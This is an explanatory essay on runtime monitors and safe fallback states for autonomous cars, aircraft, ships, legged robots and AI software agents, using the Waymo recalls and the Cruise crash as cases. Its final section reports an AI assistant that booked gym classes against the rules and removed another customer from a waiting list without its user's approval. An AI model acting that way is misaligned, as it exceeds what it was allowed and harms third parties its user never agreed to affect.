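An automatic stop doesn't depend on a driver's reaction time, but something still has to trigger it. The Uber car in Tempe had working brakes but didn't predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. A runtime monitor is responsible for triggering the stop, and it checks during operation whether the system and its inputs can still be trusted. It can miss a real problem or raise a false alarm, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

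### What can trigger a fallback

Hardware faults are usually the easiest problems to detect, because engineers can specify exactly what a working part does. For example, a brake controller might send a short signal every 50 milliseconds, and the monitor might raise an alarm after three missing signals. A car at 30 metres per second travels 4.5 metres in those 150 milliseconds. Monitors can also check voltages, temperatures and whether a message arrived intact. But a camera whose picture has frozen may still send a valid image on schedule, and a reserve pump that has seized shows no symptom until the car needs it. Hardware checks also can't detect that a program is badly designed if the computer executes it correctly.

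A monitor can also compare current conditions with the limits of the operational design domain (ODD). This is simple for speed, location and time of day. It is much harder for a closed lane, a police officer directing traffic or black ice, because the car first has to detect them, often with the same cameras and neural networks that it uses for driving. If the network fails to detect a row of cones, the ODD check will classify the road as normal. The check also covers only the conditions that the designers anticipated and listed.

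Disagreement between sensors can reveal errors that no single sensor shows. Suppose two independent sensors measure a car's position, each with a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.5 metres. The difference between their readings then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.7 metres. A monitor might raise an alarm when the difference exceeds three times that, or 2.1 metres. If the errors follow a normal distribution, chance alone will produce such a difference in 0.27% of comparisons, which at ten comparisons a second means 97 false alarms an hour.

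Requiring three large differences in a row between the two sensors cuts false alarms to about one in 1,400 hours and delays a real alarm by only 0.2 seconds. But the calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent, and a reflection that confuses a sensor may persist for several seconds. The monitor also can't identify which sensor is wrong, and it detects nothing if both are wrong in the same way, for instance because both rely on the same outdated map.

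For learned components, designers often use the network's uncertainty as the signal to fall back. An object classifier gives each possible class a score, and a low top score suggests uncertainty. However, the scores only compare classes the network was trained on, so it may classify an overturned trailer as a bridge with a high score. Another method is to train several networks from different random starting points and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) tested this with five versions of a network that guides a taxiing aircraft. The networks gave the same wrong answer in some positions and disagreed in others where the aircraft would have stayed on the runway.

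Confident errors are the most dangerous kind for a monitor that relies on the network's uncertainty, because there is none to detect. Training more networks on the same images may not help if the images themselves make the mistake more likely.

An out-of-distribution detector scores how much an input differs from the training data. Sinha and colleagues illustrate the need for one with 20 simulated runs of a taxiing aircraft whose vision network was trained only on data from clear mornings. In each run, rain began after 20 seconds, the network's estimates deteriorated immediately, and the aircraft ran off the runway.

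How unusual an input is does not always match how dangerous it is. A pink lorry may look unlike anything in the training data and still be easy to avoid, while an ordinary painted line can badly mislead a network. Zheng and colleagues find that autonomous vehicle planners usually handle physical hazards with formal guarantees, but that protection against out-of-distribution inputs still relies heavily on testing.

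### Setting the threshold from past failures

Many monitors produce a score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be to start a fallback. Conformal prediction sets this threshold using past cases. Engineers collect n inputs that led to failure and that they did not use to train the detector. They calculate the detector's danger score for each input and sort the scores from lowest to highest. If they are willing to miss a share α of failures, they set the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where

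k = α(n + 1), rounded down

With 999 recorded failures and α = 1%, k is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. The system falls back whenever the score reaches the threshold.

If the next failure arises in the same way as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The detector misses the failure only if that score is among the ten lowest, so the chance of a miss is at most 1%.

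Sinha and colleagues note that the quality of the detector's score affects how cautious their system is, but not whether the guarantee holds. A detector that assigned scores at random would also miss at most 1% of failures, but it would raise an alarm for about 99% of safe inputs.

A 1% miss rate is an average over all failures, so it can hide a serious weakness. If 5% of the recorded failures happened at night, the detector could miss a fifth of those and none of the others, and its overall miss rate would still be 1%. Engineers can set a separate threshold for night driving, but they need enough recorded night failures to do so.

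The guarantee also requires the new case and the recorded cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A change in conditions breaks this assumption. If engineers calibrate a detector on dry roads and failures on ice tend to score lower, more than 1% of the icy failures will fall below the threshold, and engineers won't be able to tell from the calculation. Recalibrating for ice requires recorded failures on ice, which are dangerous to collect outside a simulator or test track.

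Consecutive camera images pose a similar problem because they are nearly identical. A detector that misses a hazard in one image will probably miss it in the next, even if its miss rate per image is only 1%. Sinha and colleagues therefore adapted the method to give a guarantee for a whole run instead of for each image.

### Learning to recognise a controller's failures

Chakraborty and colleagues trained a detector to recognise inputs that lead to failure, whether or not the inputs are unusual. They studied a simulated Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second. A network estimated the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line from images taken by a camera on the right wing, and a simple controller used these estimates to steer. Leaving the runway counted as a failure.

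To find the failures, they computed a backward reachable tube, here the set of states from which this controller would take the aircraft off the runway within ten seconds. Because the tube is specific to this controller, it includes states from which a better one could have recovered. They sampled about a million states in the flight simulator X-Plane and trained another network to approximate the tube. The computation took about 15 hours, whereas they estimate that simulating a run from every sampled state would have taken 70 days.

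Some of the failures were predictable, such as those that began with the aircraft close to the runway's edge and pointing outwards. Others were harder to foresee. From one position in the morning, the vision network mistook a stripe along the side of the runway for the centre line and steered the aircraft off. At night the stripe wasn't visible to the network, and the aircraft taxied correctly from the same position.

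They then labelled images as safe or unsafe according to the tube and trained a detector on 240,000 of them, taken on three runways in the morning and at night. Conformal prediction set the threshold so that the detector should catch 99.5% of failures. It had to raise an alarm whenever it put the probability of failure at 1.9% or more. The tests used evening images from those three runways and from two others, Newark and San Francisco. In clear weather, the results were:

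| Runway | In the training data | Failures caught | Images judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | Yes | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| Atlanta | Yes | 99.9% | 94.3% |
| Eielson | Yes | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Newark | No | 98.1% | 89.0% |
| San Francisco | No | 99.9% | 72.3% |

The detector missed 1.9% of failures at Newark, nearly four times the intended 0.5%. At San Francisco it missed almost none but misjudged 28% of the images, nearly always by raising a false alarm. Chakraborty and colleagues caution that the guarantee does not strictly apply to these tests, because the calibration set had no images taken in the evening or at either of the new runways. When they added images from the test conditions to the calibration set, the average share of failures caught rose from 99.2% to 99.5% across clear and overcast weather, but the share of images judged correctly fell from 89.8% to 87.3%.

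The detector learned that side stripes were dangerous. However, one of the test runways had yellow lines that caused the vision network to fail, and the detector predicted those failures poorly because none of the training runways had yellow lines. It also made mistakes near the boundary of the tube, where two almost identical images can have different outcomes.

Measuring the vision network's errors would not have been a good substitute, because the controller corrected some large errors before they mattered, while some small ones built up until the aircraft left the runway.

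In a test of the detector with a fallback, the aircraft slowed by 0.01 metres per second after each image that raised an alarm. This cut the unsafe share of the examined states from 25.75% to 14.83%, a reduction of 42%. That is modest for a detector that catches about 99% of failures, probably largely because the fallback slows the aircraft so gradually. At 25 images a second, even continuous alarms would reduce its speed by only 0.25 metres per second every second. Stopping from 5 metres per second would take 20 seconds and 50 metres, by which time an aircraft heading for the edge could be off the runway. Some starting states were also too close to the edge for the aircraft to turn back in time.

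### When nearly every alarm is false

Chakraborty and colleagues tested positions across the whole width of the runway, with headings up to 30 degrees off, so failures were common in their data. Failures would be rare in ordinary service, so any given alarm would be less likely to indicate a real one.

Suppose one hour of driving in 10,000 is critical, meaning that the car needs to fall back. A detector catches 99% of critical hours and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. Over a million hours, the results would be:

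| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 critical hours | 99 | 1 |
| 999,900 other hours | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1%. In general, if p is the share of hours that are critical, r the share of those that the detector catches and f the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

If the detector caught every critical hour, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 0.98% to 0.99%. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could raise no more than about one false alarm in 10,000 hours.

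A detector can be worth having even if 99% of its alarms are false, depending on how dangerous a needless stop is. In the invented motorway figures used earlier, a car with working sensors that pulls onto the shoulder causes an injury in 9 stops out of 100,000, so 9,999 needless stops would cause about 0.9 injuries. The 99 justified stops would prevent more injuries than that if driving on in a critical hour carried more than about a 0.9% chance of injury. If the car could only stop in its lane, at 21 injuries per 100,000 stops, this threshold would be about 2.1%.

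Needless stops can injure people, delay passengers and block roads. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would make about 100 such stops daily, which gives the operator a strong incentive to make the detector less sensitive. Concerned about false alarms, Uber designed its software in Tempe to wait one second before emergency braking.

A system can reduce the disruption from false alarms by responding more mildly at first, for example by slowing down. In the taxiing study, a single false alarm barely slowed the aircraft. The system can also check each alarm again. If a second check confirmed 98% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, about 97 real and 500 false alarms would remain in the example above. The share of real alarms would rise from 1% to about 16%, but the system would miss three critical hours instead of one.

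A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, could do this second check. It might recognise that the traffic lights ahead are cargo on the back of a lorry. But if its answer took two seconds, a car at 30 metres per second would travel 60 metres, so the car would have to slow down or keep a fallback available while it waited. The model also can't catch a case for which the first detector raised no alarm. And if it uses the same blurred image, it may confirm more than 5% of the false alarms.

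### Waymo's closed lanes

Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator in July, describes one incident from 11 April and five from 19 April in Phoenix. In each, a car failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into a planned construction zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

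Waymo said that in the May incidents its software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Better detection would help only with the first problem, because a car that detects the cones but drives between them to avoid something it ranks as worse has a planning problem.

Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. The update was meant to correct both faults, and it also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. A false alarm that slows a car is less disruptive than one that stops it. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones better and improved remote staff's ability to help a car that had entered one.

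The incidents continued in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cites the documents for a new recall and reports eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. If these dates are right, three cars entered closed lanes even after this further update. However, Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that three cars did so on US Route 101 on 5 November. If that is the same incident, it happened before the update.

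California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo later suspended freeway trips nationwide. Besides the construction zones, the department cited a car that had tried to pass a police traffic break. In a traffic break, Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic. According to Potter, the department wants proof, before letting Waymo back on the freeways, that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

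The recall covers 4,488 vehicles. Rivers reports that Waymo has no permanent fix yet and is keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime. A second recall, filed the same day, concerns junctions where a person directs traffic by hand.

The failures in these counts came in groups, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three in November. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so their errors are not independent. If Waymo learns of the first error quickly enough, it can send the other cars another way. The counts don't give an error rate, because they leave out the closures that Waymo's cars handled correctly.

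### When better detection is not enough

Better detectors could prevent some of these failures. Training images with yellow lines would probably have helped the taxiing detector, and better recognition of closure signs might have stopped the cars in Phoenix. Where a road agency publishes a list of closures, a car can also check it, which works even if the car's cameras miss the cones. But the list can't include a traffic break that the police start without notice.

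Detection does not help if the system then responds badly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came to an impassable flooded stretch of road in April. The car detected the water and slowed down, but did not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. In both cases the cars had begun the right response, so a more sensitive detector would have changed little.

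Some hazards can't be detected in time by any monitor. For example, a car's sensors can't detect a pedestrian hidden behind a van, so some planners slow the car in case someone is there.

Detecting an error that the main system is confident about requires a source of information that does not share the mistake. Fallback-Safe MPC can land a drone without its camera, but a monitor still has to detect that the camera's estimates are wrong.

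Designers can sometimes remove the need for detection. Many heavy lorries use air pressure to hold back spring-loaded brakes, so if a hose bursts and the pressure falls, the springs apply the brakes without a computer having to detect the leak. Waymo's withdrawal from freeways works in a similar way. A car that stays off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane, even if it recognises cones poorly, but it also can't use the open lanes.

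A less drastic option is to let the car continue only while it can confirm that the way is clear. A remotely driven vehicle, for example, might stop unless it receives a signal every half second. Similarly, a car checking a lane would have to establish that it was open, instead of looking for signs that it was closed, and would stop if it recognised nothing. The car would miss many fewer hazards but would sometimes stop needlessly, and it would still be unprotected if its network confidently classified a closed lane as open.

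All of these designs depend on a safe default. Spring-loaded brakes are a good default on most roads, but not if the hose bursts while the lorry is on a level crossing.

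## Whether there is always a safe state to reach

Most fallbacks for road vehicles stop the vehicle, on the assumption that it does little harm when stationary. The lorry stopped on a level crossing is one exception, and some other machines, such as aircraft in flight, can't stop at all.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car ran over her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise (2024) later released an investigation that includes a partly redacted technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the investigation's separate timelines. The main events, timed from the moment the car hit her, were:

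| Seconds | Event | Car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | Pedestrian steps onto the crossing against the signal | 9 km/h |
| −5.3 | She leaves the car's lane and enters the Nissan's | 22 km/h |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her without braking | 28 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the car's lane, 6.5 metres ahead | 30 km/h |
| −0.25 | The car commands braking and steering | 31 km/h |
| 0 | The car's front bumper hits her | 30 km/h |
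| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over | Rising to 12 km/h |
| 5.8 | A monitor detects mismatched wheel speeds and triggers a stop | Falling |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 6 metres further on | 0 |

The car had tracked the pedestrian correctly for more than half a minute. It accelerated while she was still in its lane because it predicted she would be out of the way in time. Its predictions for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but the software checked only whether either would cross the car's path. After the Nissan hit her, the car recognised her only intermittently. It finally braked because something was in the road ahead.

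Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely only by braking the instant she landed in its lane. It added that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This second conclusion seems to underestimate the car's ability to stop. At its recorded speeds, the car was about 23 metres from where it would hit her when the Nissan struck her, and it could have stopped in about 16 metres with a one-second delay and braking at 4 m/s².

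A separate collision detector, which selects a response based on what the car has hit and where, triggered the attempt to pull over. It located the impact from the positions of tracked objects just before the collision. The pedestrian was so low and close that the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The detector therefore classified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to stop at the edge of the road. It would have made an emergency stop if the impact had been classified as frontal.

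The car was already in the outermost lane, so it didn't need to move. However, its map mislabelled the lane's edge, and the software rejected the place where the car had stopped. The car also failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian, but this didn't affect the choice, because its detector treats anything that isn't a vehicle as a possible person.

A camera on the left side showed her legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. The car stopped only because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and a monitor treated the difference as a fault in the car. Koopman reports that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

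When the car first stopped, a person was trapped underneath, so no harmless state was available. Staying still was the least harmful option, but the car started moving again after a twentieth of a second. The usual definition of a minimal risk condition would not have helped, because it refers to the risk of a crash and the crash had already happened.

Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but by then it was already moving. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote help after any collision. He also argues that it should not move until it has established where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone underneath. Exponent found that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

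Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars. It told NHTSA that the fault could recur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. According to Fortune (2023), the company said its new software would keep the cars stationary in similar cases.

### Blocked roads and ambulances

Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the road quickly because the company had drawn heavy criticism when its cars blocked traffic. San Francisco's fire chief at the time, Jeanine Nicholson, said in August 2023 that her department had recorded 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work that year.

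The problem has continued as fleets have grown. In July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews (NHTSA, 2026). It described cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA rejected the idea that such cases are rare, but gave no number. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a bystander in Austin filmed a Waymo car blocking an ambulance after a gunman had killed three people outside a bar.

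Neither the San Francisco count nor NHTSA's letter separates cars that failed to notice an emergency from cars that noticed something and stopped in the wrong place. Only the second group is evidence against stopping as a fallback. A more useful count would record why each car stopped, how long it stayed and whether it delayed anyone. It would also include the number of trips, since a fleet that doubles in size may cause twice as many obstructions even if its cars perform no worse.

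Blocked roads also have to be weighed against the crashes that robotaxis avoid. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that made this comparison. According to Waymo's data, its cars have far fewer serious injury crashes than human drivers, but CNN found that they disrupt emergency work and have close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Crash statistics would not include an injury caused by a late ambulance.

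Under California's current rules, an autonomous car that has stopped may still have to move. Since July 2026, the state's emergency crews have been able to send a company a digital boundary around an incident. According to FOX LA's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* (2026), the company must then make its cars leave or avoid the area within two minutes. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports a further rule that penalises companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes.

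### What Texas requires

Texas took a different approach in 2025, when its legislature passed *S.B. No. 2807*. The law requires every driverless vehicle to be able to reach a minimal risk condition if its driving system fails and can no longer drive. It defines that condition in almost the same words as J3016 and doesn't specify where the vehicle should stop, so a car stopped across the entrance to a fire station could meet the definition.

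Since 28 May 2026, companies have needed state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially in Texas (Texas DMV, *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements*, 2026). The company or manufacturer states in writing that each vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition, and the department must approve any application that meets the requirements. The law does not require a test of the manoeuvre or a safety case.

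Companies must also give the state's public safety department a plan for emergency crews. The plan must cover how to contact support staff while the vehicle is operating, how to tell whether the driving system is engaged, and how to move or tow the vehicle safely. Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) listed plans from 16 developers in February. Such a plan could have mattered in the Cruise crash, where firefighters used the car's communication link to ask remote staff to keep it still while they freed the pedestrian.

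Texas has a narrow power to withdraw a company's authorisation on the grounds of unsafe operation. Texas DMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026) states that the department can act only if a vehicle is operating in a way that could cause serious bodily injury. A car that holds up an ambulance might meet this test if the delay endangered a patient, but one that blocks a junction for an hour probably would not. The department must also give the company a reasonable period to correct the problem before imposing a restriction.

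Police can still issue ordinary traffic citations to the company, but Texas cities can't adopt their own rules for driverless vehicles. San Francisco, by contrast, was considering local fines in July 2026, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). Companies in Texas have one set of rules across the state, but a city whose fire engines keep encountering stopped robotaxis has to rely on traffic law or persuade the state to act.

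### How long the car will stand there

The best stopping place depends partly on how long the car will stay. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that stopping in lane costs 1 unit of risk, plus 0.5 for every minute the car stands there. Driving to the shoulder costs 4 units, because the car has to cross traffic, but only 0.05 a minute afterwards. For a wait of t minutes, the totals are

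lane: 1 + 0.5t

shoulder: 4 + 0.05t

The two losses are equal when 0.45t = 3, or after about 6.7 minutes. If someone can restart the car within two minutes, the loss is 2 units for stopping in the lane and 4.1 for stopping on the shoulder. If a recovery truck takes half an hour, the loss is 16 in the lane and 5.5 on the shoulder.

The car has to choose between the lane and the shoulder before it knows how long it will wait. Suppose that remote staff clear the problem in two minutes in 80% of cases, and the car waits 40 minutes for a truck in the other 20%. The lane would be better for the most likely wait of two minutes, but the average wait is 9.6 minutes, which gives a risk of 5.8 in the lane and about 4.5 on the shoulder. The car should use the average because risk rises steadily with time, so a few long waits can change which option is safer. A fleet-wide problem such as the San Francisco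 power cut lengthens every car's wait at once, so an average from ordinary days would be too low.

Uncertainty about damage pushes the other way. Let the drive to the shoulder cost 20 units instead of 4 if the car has unknowingly lost its side sensors, and let p be the probability that it has. The shoulder then costs 4 + 16p + 0.05t on average, and the break-even wait becomes

t = (3 + 16p) ÷ 0.45

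When p is 10%, the car should cross only if it expects to wait more than 10.2 minutes. When p is 50%, the threshold is 24.4 minutes.

A car can also stop, find out more, and then decide. Take a 30-minute wait and a 50% chance of damage, and suppose a remote operator needs one minute to establish whether the sensors work:

| Choice | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 16.0 |
| Drive to the shoulder at once | 13.5 |
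| Stop, check for one minute, then cross only if undamaged | 11.5 |

Stopping and spending a minute in lane to check adds a loss of 1.5 units, but it avoids the worst outcome. This supports Koopman's case for a brief wait after a collision, as long as the operator answers quickly and can detect the damage. If the chance of damage were only 5%, the expected loss would be 6.3 units for driving straight to the shoulder and about 7.4 for checking first.

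The harm per minute can also change after the car has stopped. If an ambulance arrives behind it and the harm from blocking the lane rises to 5 units a minute, the break-even wait falls from 6.7 minutes to about 36 seconds. Even if the car's first choice was right, it would then need to reconsider, and it can do so only if it still has power, working sensors or someone able to move it.

### Aircraft cannot stop

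An aeroplane in flight cannot stop the way a car can stop in its lane. If its only engine fails, it can glide, but it can reach fewer places as it descends. With an illustrative glide ratio of 9 to 1, an aeroplane 1,500 metres above flat ground can cover 13.5 kilometres in still air. If there is no suitable field or runway within that distance, a safe landing may be impossible, however well the autopilot flies.

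If the pilot can no longer fly but the aircraft still works, an emergency autoland system can take over. Garmin's Autoland, which US regulators first approved in 2020, starts when someone on board presses a button or when the system detects that the pilot isn't responding. It chooses an airport using factors such as weather, fuel, terrain and runway length, and announces the emergency by radio. It then lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. This process may take many minutes, and most of the aircraft must keep working throughout.

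Garmin reported the first use of Autoland in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland activated automatically and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the pilots had put on oxygen masks and were able to fly, but chose to leave the system in control. The landing shows the whole sequence can work outside a test. It is weaker evidence of how Autoland would perform with an unconscious pilot, because the two pilots could have taken over.

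After landing, the aircraft stands on the runway with its engines off. The people inside are safe, but the aircraft blocks the runway for the next one due to land. Controllers can manage this because the system transmits its destination early, which gives them time to direct other aircraft away. A driverless car that stops in a motorway lane has no controller to divert the traffic behind it.

### Ships can drift, sometimes

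A ship that loses propulsion six nautical miles from rocks and drifts toward them at one knot will take six hours to reach them, which may be enough time to restart an engine or wait for a tug. From half a nautical mile away, it will take 30 minutes. In a narrow channel, losing power can be disastrous within minutes. The container ship *Dali* lost power as it left Baltimore in March 2024 and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge, which collapsed, killing six road workers.

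The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has therefore drafted its code for autonomous cargo ships around multiple fallback states. In the drafts, designers prepare these states for a ship that can no longer stay within its operational envelope, which is roughly the maritime counterpart of an operational design domain (ODD). Depending on the ship and the place, the ship might hold position with its thrusters, anchor, sail slowly to sheltered water or drift. Anchoring needs a suitable depth and seabed, and holding position needs power and a reliable position estimate.

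A ship may have to switch to a different fallback as its situation worsens. A ship that holds position during a storm will eventually run short of fuel, and one that drifts safely at noon may be close to a shipping lane by evening. The IMO's timetable called for a voluntary code in May 2026 and a mandatory one in force from 2032, so for some years much will depend on what national authorities accept.

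### Legged robots fall

Cutting the power is a common way to make an industrial machine safe. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop removes power from the motors immediately. A category 1 stop uses power to bring the machine to rest and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop brings the machine to rest and leaves the power on.

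A two-legged robot stays upright only by constantly adjusting its motors, so cutting motor power with a category 0 stop makes it collapse. If a hypothetical 70-kilogram robot's centre of mass drops 0.7 metres when it falls, the fall releases 70 × 9.8 × 0.7, or about 480 joules, and the robot may land on the person who pressed the stop button. If it crouches first, so that the remaining drop is only 0.3 metres, the fall releases about 206 joules. Crouching requires power for another second or two, and the robot can't do it safely if the fault is in a knee motor.

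Keeping the robot balanced on the spot would avoid the fall, but that is a category 2 stop, which leaves the motors powered. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, accepts only categories 0 and 1, because a machine with live motors may move again. That rule makes sense for a robot arm bolted to the floor, but a balancing robot has to be lying, kneeling or otherwise supported before anyone can switch it off safely.

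An ISO working group has been drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Continued balancing may be dangerous for a person trapped under or against the robot, while a sudden collapse is dangerous for a person standing beside it. The standard has to address both cases, and a single button can't trigger the right response in each unless the robot or the person pressing the button can tell which case applies.

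### Stopping at once or carrying on

Even so, an immediate stop has strong advantages for a road vehicle. It needs brakes, some steering and a few seconds of power. It doesn't depend on finding a gap in traffic or on a correct map of the shoulder, and engineers can test it thoroughly. For example, testing a stop in lane at five speeds on four road surfaces involves 20 combinations. Testing a pull-over manoeuvre at the same speeds and on the same surfaces, but also with three traffic densities, four kinds of shoulder and six sensor faults, involves 1,440.

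A stop is also the natural choice when the car's systems can't identify what is wrong. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium lists cases in which stopping in the current path may be the best or only option, including a broken axle, conflicting readings from several sensors, a swarm of insects that blocks the sensors, and heavy traffic that would keep the car from reaching the roadside before its reserve power ran out. It recommends that vehicles remain able to make a controlled stop throughout a fallback and, once stopped, stay in place without needing power.

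Continuing can be safer than stopping, because a stop can create a new hazard. For instance, a car with a minor fault might stop on a blind bend that it could have driven through safely at reduced speed. Continuing also leaves the option of stopping later, whereas a stopped car may be unable to restart. However, a car that continues must rely on equipment and judgement that may themselves be faulty.

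Cruise had a graded scheme for this decision. A car with a harmless fault could finish its shift, and one with a tolerable fault could complete its trip under tighter limits. More serious faults required it to pull over, or to slow gradually while steering away from places such as junctions. A car that had lost its main driving functions would stop quickly in its lane. The scheme ranked cars by how well they could still drive, which is sensible for a failed sensor or computer. In the October crash, however, Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed, and the car was not in a degraded state beforehand. It could drive normally but lacked accurate information about the person underneath it.

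A rule for continuing therefore has to test the car's information about its surroundings as well as its remaining equipment. After a collision, that information is least reliable and moving can do the most harm, so the evidence favours staying still until someone has checked. The case for driving on to a shoulder or car park is stronger when the car has identified a limited fault and can still monitor the road. *Classification of Minimal Risk Maneuver for Automated Driving* (Yoshino, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2022) similarly matches the manoeuvre to the condition that triggers it.

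Cars can often combine the two approaches, as in runtime assurance, by heading for the shoulder while keeping a stop in the lane available in case the gap in traffic closes. In 2019, the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium called for criteria for deciding when a vehicle should give up trying to park and stop in its path instead. Such criteria would have to account for places where stopping in the path is unacceptable. For instance, before a car enters a level crossing, it needs clear road on the far side and enough reserve power to get there, because a controlled stop on the tracks is not a safe fallback.

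## What a safe state means for AI software agents

Halting an AI software agent may not produce a safe state, even though a halted program doesn't fall over, drift onto rocks or block a railway line. These agents are language models with tools that let them run code, call other programs and send messages. They can use these tools to change databases, bank balances and other people's bookings, and the changes remain after the program stops.

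GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a small case from Australia. An AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval, and could not reverse the change. Switching the assistant off would not have put the customer back on the list.

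### Process, permissions and effects

An agent's state has at least three parts. Its running process includes the text the model is working from, its plan, and any scripts or other agents it has started. Its permissions are the passwords, access tokens and spending limits that determine what it can do. Its effects are the changes it has already made elsewhere, such as a sent email or a deleted file.

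*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents whose behaviour depends on records kept from earlier sessions. It counts these records as part of an agent's state, along with open commitments and triggers that tell the agent when to act. A stored password can keep granting access long after the user meant it to lapse, and a trigger set for Monday morning may restart an agent halted on Friday. The 435 works it reviews concentrate on how agents store and retrieve such records, and the rarest capability was rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state.

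A safe state therefore has to cover all three parts. The system isn't in a safe state if the model has stopped but a script it started is still deleting files. The effects are the hardest part to control in ISO/IEC's sense, because they are often in other organisations' systems, where the operator may be unable to see or change them.

### Halted after eighty refunds

Suppose a shop asks an agent to move 1,000 customer records to a new table in the same database and to refund 200 of those customers £40 each. An employee notices that the refunds are going to the wrong people and orders the agent to stop. By then the agent has moved 600 records and sent 80 refunds. It has also requested an 81st refund but has not received a reply.

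The database can treat the transfer of all the records as one atomic transaction, in which either every change takes effect or none does. Since the agent had not finished, the database can discard the 600 changes and leave the old table as it was. If the agent had deleted and copied records one at a time, a halt after a deletion but before the copy could have lost a customer's record. A half-finished transaction is a poor place to stop for long because it may lock records that other staff need, much as a car stopped in its lane blocks traffic.

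The 80 refunds have reached other people's accounts, so the shop cannot roll them back. It can only compensate for them with another action, such as charging the customers again. Some customers may have closed their cards or may dispute the charge. If that happens with 5% of them, the shop loses four refunds, or £160. Even when the charge succeeds, the customer has received a payment and then a bill without an explanation for either.

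Nobody at the shop knows whether the 81st refund went through. An error message wouldn't settle the question, because a payment service can send the money and then fail to report it. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) makes this point about remote services in general. Some services accept a unique identifier with each request and record it, so they can recognise a repeat and avoid paying twice. If the service keeps no such record, the agent can't make up for it by keeping its own.

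The employee's order to halt therefore leads to four different operations:

| Operation | What it does | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Halting | Prevents further actions | No 82nd refund |
| Rolling back | Restores an earlier state | The database discards 600 changes |
| Compensating | Offsets an effect with a new action | The shop charges 80 customers |
| Handing over | Gives someone else the unfinished work | An employee traces the 81st refund |

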